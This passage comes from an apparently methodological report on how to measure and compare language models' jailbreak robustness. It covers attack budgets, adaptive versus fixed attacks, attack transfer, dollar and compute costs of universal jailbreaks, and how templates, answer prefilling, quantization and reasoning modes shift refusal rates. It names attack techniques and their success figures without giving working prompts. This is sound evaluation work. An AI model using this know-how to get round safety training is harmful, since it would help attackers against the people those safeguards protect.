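Nguyen, Menon and colleagues produced another reversal, in the ranking of two attacks on the open-weight model Vicuna. A rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests when it could run five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while a science-fiction template succeeded on 32% with a single response. When they cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave the template five responses, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the template on 66%. The rewriting attack then had fewer starting points as well as fewer responses, so the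 number of attempts doesn't explain the whole change in the rates.

This arithmetic assumes that repeated attempts differ. If a tester sends an identical prompt to a model with its randomness switched off, a hundred attempts amount to little more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request, taking the median across requests and dividing it by the number of attempts. A result close to 1 means nearly every attempt produced a new response.

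Nguyen, Menon and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of attempts, because a single percentage can't show how quickly success rises with more attempts. Readers can then find the success rate at the budget that fits the attacker they have in mind.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testers can give every model the same number of attempts and still differ in whether the attacker learns from them. A fixed attack set is a list of prompts that the tester prepares in advance and sends to every model. It takes few resources to run, and other people can repeat it. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to how a particular model or defence behaves, as a determined criminal would.

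Fixed attack sets can make defences look much stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using the attack they thought most likely to work on each, and broke all 12 fully or substantially. They argue that a defence should withstand the strongest possible attacker, who adapts to its design and has no artificial limit on computing power. That standard is sensible for deciding whether a defence works but less useful for ranking models. People found successful attacks on all 13 models in Gray Swan's contest, so a comparison with no limit on effort could end with every model failing.

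*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for several defences on the open-weight model Qwen3-4B. The defences kept the attack success rate low under the built-in attacks of AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection in agents, but the rate rose to as much as 50% under adaptive attacks. However, the built-in attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks covered only 40, drawn from cases already known to be vulnerable. Some of the gap therefore comes from the choice of cases. The adaptive results still show that the defences can fail, but it is uncertain how much of the increase is due to the adaptive attacks themselves.

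In an adaptive test, the models receive different prompts, so the tester has to equalise the attack effort by using the same attacker, number of rounds and stopping rule for each model. CAISI did something close to this with its automated attacks on GLM-5.2 and other models.

Effort is harder to equalise in a public contest, where participants choose which models to attack. Gray Swan listed the anonymous models in a different random order for each participant. Dziemian and colleagues report that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and that the number of attackers had no clear link to the success rate. However, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Contests also go out of date as attacks and models change, so Gray Swan repeats this one with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

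### Attacks developed on another model

Developing new attacks for every model takes a lot of work, so testers often develop them on one model and replay them on the rest, as Chen and colleagues did with their stand-in agent. The results then depend on which model the testers used to develop the attacks.

After the first contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

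CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which covers the same contest, concludes that attacks developed on more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, but not the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions to overcome strong safety training, and that many models share this weakness, while simpler tricks are enough against weaker models.

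This makes it easy for a tester to bias her results by accident. Suppose she develops her attacks on a weak open-weight model because she can run it herself as often as she likes. If she then replays them on a robust closed model, almost none will work, and the closed model will look nearly invulnerable, even though an attacker who worked on it directly would sometimes succeed.

Starting from the robust model causes the opposite problem. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 Opus attacks on Opus itself, at least half worked again. The same attacks had a success rate of only 44% on at least one other model, so Opus would no longer rank first in a comparison based on those attacks alone.

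The replay also changed the bottom of the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the easiest model to attack in the contest, but in the replay, attacks succeeded on it 45% of the time, less often than on Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Most of the replayed attacks came from less robust models, and the set included each model's own attacks.

Contestants could adapt a method that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates, and 44 attacks is a small sample. Even so, the asymmetry appears across the whole set of models. A tester who has to replay attacks can reduce the bias by using equal numbers of attacks from several source models, reporting results by source, and scoring each model without the attacks developed against it.

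### What an attack costs in dollars

Counting attempts treats them all as equal, although one may be a sentence copied from a forum and another may take hours of computation to produce. Most researchers don't account for this difference. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, 20 of the 28 earlier studies judged attacks by success rate alone. A cost measure instead estimates what an attacker must spend to reach a given result.

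Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this for the research organisation FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They tested only closed models, but their method could also apply to open-weight ones. They searched for universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. An attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't need to start again for each question.

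They gathered 67 techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and text encodings, and these can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500. To save money, they tested the combinations in stages. Each one had to work on half of 8 requests in a field, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72.

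The simplest measure divides the total spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That comes to about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who picks combinations at random, screens each on 8 requests, and runs the promising ones on 103 to confirm that they are universal. A sample of 103 is large enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable reliability. The expected cost is

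price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried per success × redundancy

As an invented example, suppose each attempt costs 5 cents and one combination in ten passes the screen. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × (103 − 8) = 17.5 attempts per combination on average. If one combination in 50 proves universal, the expected cost is 50 × 17.5 × $0.05, or about $44. The redundancy factor raises this cost when the successes are near copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to find any of ten versions of one trick than any of ten unrelated tricks. If the factor were 2, the cost would be about $88.

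By this method, a universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. In biology, the search found none for either model. It found none in any field for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A search that finds no working combination still gives a finite lower bound on the cost. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working ones could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence (the "rule of three" in statistics). Timm and colleagues put that upper limit into their formula and report a cost of more than $14,200.

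This lower bound depends on the size of the search as much as the strength of the model. If a search ten times as large also found nothing, the bound would rise roughly tenfold even though the model hadn't changed. All twelve pairings of model and field without a success have the same bound, so it can't rank them. It also applies only to an average attacker using FAR.AI's techniques. A lucky attacker could succeed on the first try, and one with a better technique might spend far less.

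### What an attack costs in computation

Another approach is to count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Unlike a dollar figure, this count doesn't depend on hardware or prices. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) adds up the operations performed by the target model, the judge and any model that helps write the attacks.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, with three attacks. The first was GCG. In the second, PAIR, another model rewrites the request after each failure. The third picks at random from eight ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten attempts per request. The researchers then plotted the share of requests that had succeeded against the average computation spent, and read off the computation needed to succeed on half the requests.

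The curves show differences between attacks that have the same final success rate. All three attacks eventually succeeded on every request against the base version of Tulu 3, which had no post-training. But GCG needed 59 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, while the templates needed 9 trillion.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found two real models whose ranking reverses, much like that of Models C and D. Against PAIR, the ordinary Qwen3-4B was more robust than a version with extra safety training at low budgets, but less robust at high ones. After ten attempts, the success rates were 98% for the ordinary model and 75% for the safety-trained one. GCG gave the opposite ranking, succeeding on 36% of requests to the ordinary model and 67% to the safety-trained one. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the extra training used attacks written in natural language, which GCG's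 strings do not resemble. Which of the two models is more robust therefore depends on the attack and, with PAIR, also on the budget.

An average can also hide targets that take little computation to attack. For the safety-trained version, the computation that the templates needed to succeed on half the requests varied about fivefold across kinds of harm. Harassment required the most and cybercrime the least.

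### Objections to cost measures

Attacking a larger model takes more computation simply because running it does. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the computation GCG needed to succeed on half the requests rose twentyfold between the smallest Qwen2.5 model and one about fifteen times its size. Since each step of GCG consists mainly of running the target model, size alone would account for most of that increase. GCG's success rate also fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was somewhat more resistant. With the templates, the computation needed rose 2.8 times, but the success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

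Dollar estimates are similarly flawed because they can change when the model's robustness doesn't. If a company doubled the price of its model, FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of attacking it would also double. For an open-weight model, the cost depends on whether the attacker rents a server or already owns one.

Neither measure includes the attacker's skill or time. Of the 500 combinations that FAR.AI's red-teamer made by hand, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the numbers were 231 and 18. An expert would therefore spend much less on attempts than the published estimates suggest, but those estimates leave out the years it takes to become an expert. The UK AI Security Institute has reported how long its experts took to find jailbreaks, which accounts for some of what the other two measures omit.

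The estimates also depend on assumptions about how the attacker works. If the attacker skips the screening step, the typical cost across fields rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models seems more trustworthy than the dollar amounts, because it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried. They describe the figures as a relative comparison rather than an absolute price for attackers who lack FAR.AI's tools.

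The choice of attacks matters more. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them at that scale would have taken too many resources. Ehghaghi and colleagues included attacks that are refined step by step, but none designed to bypass a particular defence. A real attacker will look for the method that takes the fewest resources, and a test that omits it will overestimate the resources an attacker needs.

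An attacker may not have to develop the attack on the target model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent them to Qwen3-8B, the strings worked on 15% of requests. The rate then levelled off, so more effort on the small model would probably not have helped much. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, other people can copy it for free. With an open-weight model, an attacker can also pay once to retrain it and then needs no jailbreak.

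## Running every model under comparable conditions

The same weights can give different safety results depending on how a tester runs them. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B with the same jailbreak prompts on six inference engines, the programs that run language models. The attack success rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, about the same as the gap between second and third place in Cisco's multi-turn ranking. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all the attacks on every engine.

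### Chat template and system prompt

Developers train models to refuse inside a particular chat template, so a model may partly learn to refuse in response to the format. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives the example of STAR-1, a safety-tuned reasoning model that rejected malicious requests in its normal template but complied when the template was removed. Each model should therefore run in its own template.

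Testers should also save the exact text that reaches the model, because some engines change it. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama adds a start marker even when the user tells it to send the text unaltered. Removing the marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of maths problems by 8.3 points.

An attacker who has the weights also controls the chat template and can write the first words of the model's answer. Li, Zhen and colleagues found in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) that writing those first words raised attack success 3.4-fold on average across 32 open models, and from 0.6% to 96.5% for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. A tester who allows such changes should count them as an attack and apply them to every model.

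The system prompt mostly changes how willing a model is to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight types of system prompt and calculated two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means it refuses more requests of both kinds.

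The average c was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing. It shifted in the same direction for all 13 models, while changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A tester who used different system prompts for two models could mistake the prompts' effect for a difference in safety. The main comparison should use the same system prompt for every model, or none, and a company can add a run with the prompt it plans to deploy.

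### Sampling and output length

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists three well-known published attacks that used temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. According to *The Great Pretender*, most papers neither fix the temperature nor report it.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0, the judge's verdict changed between repeats for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1 it changed for 13% to 24%, so a single verdict was less reliable. But full compliance was least common at temperature 1, perhaps because some answers were incoherent.

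The limit on answer length also matters. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, stopped answers at 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many answers from Qwen2.5-3B opened like a refusal and were cut off at about the point where they began to comply. A judge model counted 21% of that model's answers as harmful, while Kaya's own labels gave 38%. Testers should set a generous limit and report how many answers reach it.

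### Reasoning mode

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users of Qwen3 can switch this "thinking" on or off. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) each tested the same weights with thinking on and off.

| Study | Qwen3 size (parameters) | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
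|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| | 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| | 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| | 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 8 billion | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| | 14 billion | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| | 32 billion | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Every model in the table was less safe with thinking, though the difference for Latif and colleagues' largest model was small enough to be chance. They ran their two larger models at lower numerical precision than the two smaller ones, so their figures can't separate the effect of size from that of precision.

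Other tests have produced different results. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but the smallest and largest ones riskier. Because the results conflict, a tester should run each model with thinking on and off and report the two sets of results separately.

Some models offer levels of reasoning effort instead of a switch, and the same label can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. *RT-Safe* (2026), a safety test for agents acting in a simulated physical environment, therefore treats the levels only as positions on each model's own scale. Whether more effort appears to improve safety can also depend on the starting level. One model, Sol, had a collision count of 36.8 at low effort, its default, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at higher effort, so higher effort was an improvement on low but not on medium.

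### Numerical precision

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller but changes its weights slightly through rounding. People who run models on laptops and phones usually use 4-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer.

Quantized copies of a model can refuse less often than the original and still seem to work well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by at least 12 percentage points while a measure of text quality stayed about the same or improved. The largest drop was 68 points, in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with a common method called GPTQ. In copies that used Q4_K_M, another popular 4-bit format, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points.

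Kaya found that quantization can also make a model refuse more. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. But when Kaya supplied the start of a compliant answer, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. With the 8-bit copies, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual requests, but the overall rates stayed about the same.

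To find the cause, Kaya added random errors to the models, as large as the real rounding errors, and on average these had almost no effect. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The effect therefore depends on the specific pattern of rounding errors, and the label "4-bit" alone is not enough to identify what someone tested.

Both studies used small models, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across formats. Still, the main comparison should use the files the developer released. A tester interested in a quantized copy should compare it with its original.

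### Context length and tools

A long input can change which model looks safer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into fragments and asked models to combine them. In the hardest version with no added text, gpt-oss-120b was safe on 93% of requests and Qwen3-Next on 29%. When the fragments were scattered through 64,000 tokens of text, gpt-oss-120b's rate fell to 37% and Qwen3-Next's rose to 64%. Both were safe on at least 98% of requests that appeared whole in the same amount of text. More reasoning effort improved refusals but did not close the gap.

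Fu and colleagues counted only fully harmful answers as failures, so confused answers also passed as safe. Even so, testing a model with short prompts gives little evidence of how safely it will handle long documents.

Tools and the agent framework also affect results, as DTap showed for GPT-5.2. *SWE-Test* (2026) measured ability rather than refusal by asking agents to find software vulnerabilities. At high reasoning effort, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 38.3% of trials with feedback and 18.3% without it. Agent comparisons should give every model the same tools, permissions and number of steps, and chat comparisons should switch tools off.

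### Hosting provider

Many people use open-weight models through companies that host them on their own servers. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the same model name can refer to different services, because hosts differ in context limits, precision and safety filters. Customers often can't check what they are getting. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that only one of seven hosts disclosed the precision of each model. That host, Together AI, served gpt-oss-120b in the 4-bit format MXFP4, while Groq did not say what it used.

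A host's filters can be mistaken for refusals by the model. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used a free hosting service to have gpt-oss-120b classify harmful requests. The host blocked 115 of the 520 requests in one well-known set and returned an error each time. In a safety test, scoring those errors as refusals could overstate the model's refusal rate by up to 22 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a hosted model's output repeatable. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) had eight models classify each of a set of political sentences 100 times through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five models, most of the variation arose within single hosts. On the researchers' own hardware, the results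 were perfectly repeatable.

It is safest to run open-weight models on hardware the tester controls, using one version of one inference engine. A tester who must use a hosting provider should use the same one throughout, record the date, and count blocked requests separately.

### Bare models or deployed systems

Testers disagree most about whether to include guardrails. Cisco's public leaderboard tests models without them. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced the leaderboard, call this a fair baseline across developers. A company that plans to add its own filters needs to know how the model behaves without them, and a result for fixed weights doesn't go out of date when a developer changes its filters.

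But outsiders usually can't remove a closed model's guardrails. Sambamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that some cloud providers' filters can't be disabled and may have affected their results. In practice, testers can fully follow the rule only for open-weight models or with a closed developer's cooperation.

The other rule is to test each system as an attacker would encounter it. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced Artificial Analysis' safety index, tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. CAISI took a similar approach with GLM-5.2. An attacker can turn off the classifiers on an open-weight model but not on a closed one, so testing a closed model without them would exaggerate how much help an attacker could get from it.

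Results under this rule are weak evidence about the weights. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that refusal rates differed by up to 94.5 percentage points among frontier models given identical prompts about biological research, and attributes the gap mainly to how one provider, Anthropic, gives access to its models. The rule also describes only attackers who can run the open-weight model themselves, since those who use a public chatbot built on it will face any filters its operator has added.

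The choice should follow from the claim:

| Claim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One model's training makes it refuse more reliably | Guardrails off, if the developer allows it | Bare |
| A capable criminal gets less help from one system | Guardrails on | Bare, or retrained if he could do that |
| A company's product will be safer with one model | As the company would buy it | With the company's own guardrails |

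A tester who can't switch off a closed model's guardrails can still narrow down how much they contribute. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle both text and images, distinguishes requests blocked by the system from refusals written by the model. Suppose a filter blocks 20 of 100 requests before they reach the model, and the model refuses 70 of the rest and complies with 10. Without the filter, the model would have complied with between 10 and 30, depending on how it handled the blocked requests. If an open-weight model without guardrails complied with 40, the closed model would be safer on those requests even without its filter. If the open-weight model complied with 20, the tester couldn't tell which model was safer.

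### Identical or recommended settings

Even two bare models don't have to run at the same settings. Identical settings are fair when the tester wants to isolate the models' behaviour under one stated condition, or when a company will use the same settings whichever model it picks. But a setting that suits one model may worsen another's output. Pape and colleagues note that temperature zero can make some reasoning models repeat themselves, and a model stuck in a loop may look safe because it never finishes a harmful answer.

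Testing each model with its developer's recommended settings is fairer for claims about how models behave in normal use. Li, Zhen and colleagues ran their 32 models this way, reasoning that most users keep the suggested values. But part of any difference between models may then come from the settings.

An attacker can choose the settings that work best, so a claim about determined attackers needs the worst result over a stated range of settings. Li, Zhen and colleagues ranked models by their worst results across several attacks. They tested models that let users turn thinking on or off in both modes, which gave those models about twice as many chances to record a bad result. That is reasonable if an attacker can change the mode, but it makes the ranking harder to interpret as a comparison of typical behaviour.

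### A worked specification

Suppose a tester wants to compare gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-32B, whose results differed widely in Cisco's conversations. Her claim concerns a fraudster who downloads the model, runs it with its normal settings and sends single messages, without altering the weights or the template.

| Setting | Value in the main run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | As released: MXFP4 for gpt-oss-20b, 16-bit for Qwen3-32B | A converted copy may refuse differently |
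| Chat template | Each model's own, with any date fixed | Each model learned to refuse in its own format |
| System prompt | None beyond what the template inserts | An added prompt would change willingness to refuse |
| Sampling | gpt-oss-20b: temperature 1, top-p 1. Qwen3-32B: temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | The developers recommend these values (top-p and top-k exclude unlikely words) |
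| Repetition penalty | Off for both | Some engines add one by default |
| Reasoning | Medium effort for gpt-oss-20b, thinking on for Qwen3-32B | These are the defaults, and the two scales have no common unit |
| Output limit | 32,768 tokens, including reasoning | Short limits can hide harmful answers |
| Context | The request alone, under 2,000 tokens | The claim covers single short messages |
| Tools | None | The fraudster wants text |
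| Host | The tester's own server, with one version of the engine vLLM | Outside hosts may change precision or add filters |
| Guardrails | None | The fraudster would not install any |

She then changes one setting at a time. She runs both models at temperature 0.7 with the same top-p and top-k, turns off Qwen3-32B's thinking, tries low and high effort for gpt-oss-20b, and gives both models the same safety-focused system prompt. Testing every combination would take too long, since eight settings with two values each already make 256 runs. If gpt-oss-20b does better in the main run but not when Qwen3-32B's thinking is off, she should limit her claim to Qwen3-32B with thinking on.

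## Choosing the test requests and judging the answers

Even when every model runs under comparable conditions, a test measures safety only if its requests are harmful and its judge can recognise a harmful answer. Some published tests have failed to meet one of these requirements.

### Requests that are not harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the 160 requests that they had sent to Llama 2 fifty times each. Chu and colleagues had written the requests for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 activities that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Models complied surprisingly often without any jailbreak. Success rates were as high as 52% for Vicuna 7B and reached 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content.

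The adult-content requests help explain why. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Under any reasonable reading of the policies, a model can answer both without violating them.

The political requests had a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one of them, a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests began with "Can you" and gave no details, so a model could reasonably treat them as questions about its abilities. Llama 3's response to a request for policy proposals for an unnamed candidate was a clarifying question. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5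 and GPT-4 succeeded more often in this category than in any other, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning.

This is a failure of content validity, meaning that the test's items do not represent what the test is supposed to measure. Harmless items penalise a model for being helpful, so they belong in a separate test of over-refusal.

### Building a set of requests

For their leaderboard, Timm and colleagues compiled 360 requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests whose content is harmful whatever the user's motive. To produce these, they divided each field into six subtopics and had a jailbroken DeepSeek model draft 15 requests for each subtopic. Three open-weight models rated the drafts, and the researchers chose six of each 15 to send to outside specialists.

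Two specialists rated each request on whether it made technical sense, how harmful it was, and whether someone could reword it innocently without changing its substance. A question about how to get a gun to shoot a crowd fails the last check, because someone could leave out the motive and ask only how to get a gun. The other 180 requests are openly malicious and less technical, and no specialists reviewed them.

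The specialists disagreed about some chemistry and explosives requests, which overlap with legitimate industrial work. Timm and colleagues reply that the tested models refused nearly all of these as harmful when there was no jailbreak. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is slightly circular to use the models' refusals to validate a test of whether they refuse.

The mix of topics can determine which model appears safer. Suppose Model E complies with 10% of fraud requests and 40% of hate-speech requests, while Model F complies with 30% and 16%. On 150 fraud requests and 50 hate-speech requests, E's overall rate is 17.5% and F's is 26.5%. On 50 fraud requests and 150 hate-speech requests, E's rate is 32.5% and F's is 19.5%. An equal split is easy to defend, but it is also a choice, so testers should publish the rates by topic.

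Those rates can show which model does better on fraud, but not whether a model is weaker on fraud than on hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the requests on one topic may be the equivalent of beginners' questions and those on another graduate-level ones. Comparing topics makes more sense when the requests are a sample of what people actually ask.

Near-duplicate requests also distort the mix, but they are harder to notice. If 30 of 200 requests are rewordings of one request for a phishing email, a single weakness can add 15 percentage points to a model's rate. Timm and colleagues used two models to look for duplicates in their openly malicious requests and replaced the ones they found.

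Language also limits the conclusions a test can support. For a system used in Canada, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend one definition of harm but separate test procedures in English and French. A literal translation may miss local slang or laws, and a judge that works well in English may work badly in French.

### Test requests that leak into training data

Once a set of requests is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. The model may then refuse those requests but comply with similar ones.

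Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, could check for such leaks because they used Tülu 3's public post-training data. Of the 6,532 prompts they had gathered from public safety tests, they dropped any that was an exact match or had more than half its length made up of eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training message. This removed 194 prompts, or 3%. Most of the overlap was in the wording of jailbreaks. If any prompt built on a jailbreak template matched, they removed the whole template, which eliminated 18 of 114 templates. Some of the matches were false alarms.

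Outsiders can't run this check on most open-weight models because the training data isn't public, but they can still look for signs of memorisation. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that some base models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers from tests of general ability. Giving the models no credit for those items changed their ranking. A leaked safety test would be more likely to overstate a model's safety than to understate it.

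*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies of test questions from the training data can leave behind paraphrases, discussions of the questions and synthetic examples based on them. To check for this, a tester can write new requests that match the public ones in topic and difficulty, and compare the refusal rates. If a model refuses the public requests much more often, it was probably trained on them or something close to them.

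Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, avoids leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues could check this for a set of 160 items because the set was public.

### The standard sets and their successors

Three public sets of test requests from 2024 appear in many comparisons. HarmBench has 400 requests, sorted by topic and type, and its own trained judge. StrongREJECT was a response to "empty" jailbreaks, in which a model agrees to help but provides nothing useful. Its judge scores answers from 0 to 1. SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories of risk in four groups. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists these groups as hate speech, help with crimes and other wrongs, potentially inappropriate topics, and potentially unqualified advice.

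Researchers still use all three. Li, Zhen and colleagues combined them with two other public sets to rank their 32 models. But newer work has begun to revise or replace them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) took a random 100 of HarmBench's requests and kept the 41 on which automated judges were most accurate. The judges' average accuracy was 70% on this subset, called ReliableBench, compared with below 60% on all 100. But the subset may leave out important harms because they are hard to judge. Timm and colleagues' specialist-reviewed requests and Gray Swan's private ones replace the older sets.

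### How a judge's mistakes change the result

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags. "Harmful" means harmful under the tester's written rule.

Let a be the true attack success rate. A share a of the answers is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining share, 1 − a, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. The expected measured rate is the sum:

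ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. Suppose Models G and H each give 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, so the true rate of harmful answers is 50% for both.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 76 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 16 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
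| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

H looks 14 points worse, although the judge is equally accurate on both models. The judge misses more of G's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of H's harmless ones. A tester who reports only overall accuracy would not notice the problem.

False positives matter most for very safe models. If a model's true rate is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured rate is about 5.9%, and most of the recorded successes are mistakes.

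False positives also accumulate when the tester makes many attempts and stops at the first flagged answer. With an FPR of 1% and independent mistakes, a judge has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that false positives inflated the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request rather than stopping at the first.

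### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For Model G this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for Model H it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and recommends it for AI judges. The tester estimates the TPR and FPR by having people label some of the answers.

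The correction becomes unstable as the TPR approaches the FPR, because the denominator approaches zero. If the TPR is 55% and the FPR is 45%, a one-point error in the measured rate changes the estimate by ten points. If the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about harm and the formula has no solution. The estimate can also be negative, as when a measured rate of 12% with G's error rates gives −7%, which a tester would report as zero.

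Correcting every model's results with the same pair of error rates can make a comparison worse. If the tester averages the judge's error rates for G and H, the corrected results are 38% and 62%, which widens a false gap of 14 points to 23. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated four agents whose work differed in how hard it was for a judge to assess. Using the same correction for all four gave results that were off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

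### How often judges are wrong

Timm and colleagues checked their judge, which combines three automated scores, against human labels for 600 answers. It counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The miss rate was similar for the two models with enough successful attacks to measure it, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. It varied more by topic, from 11.4% for cyber requests to 33% for biological ones.

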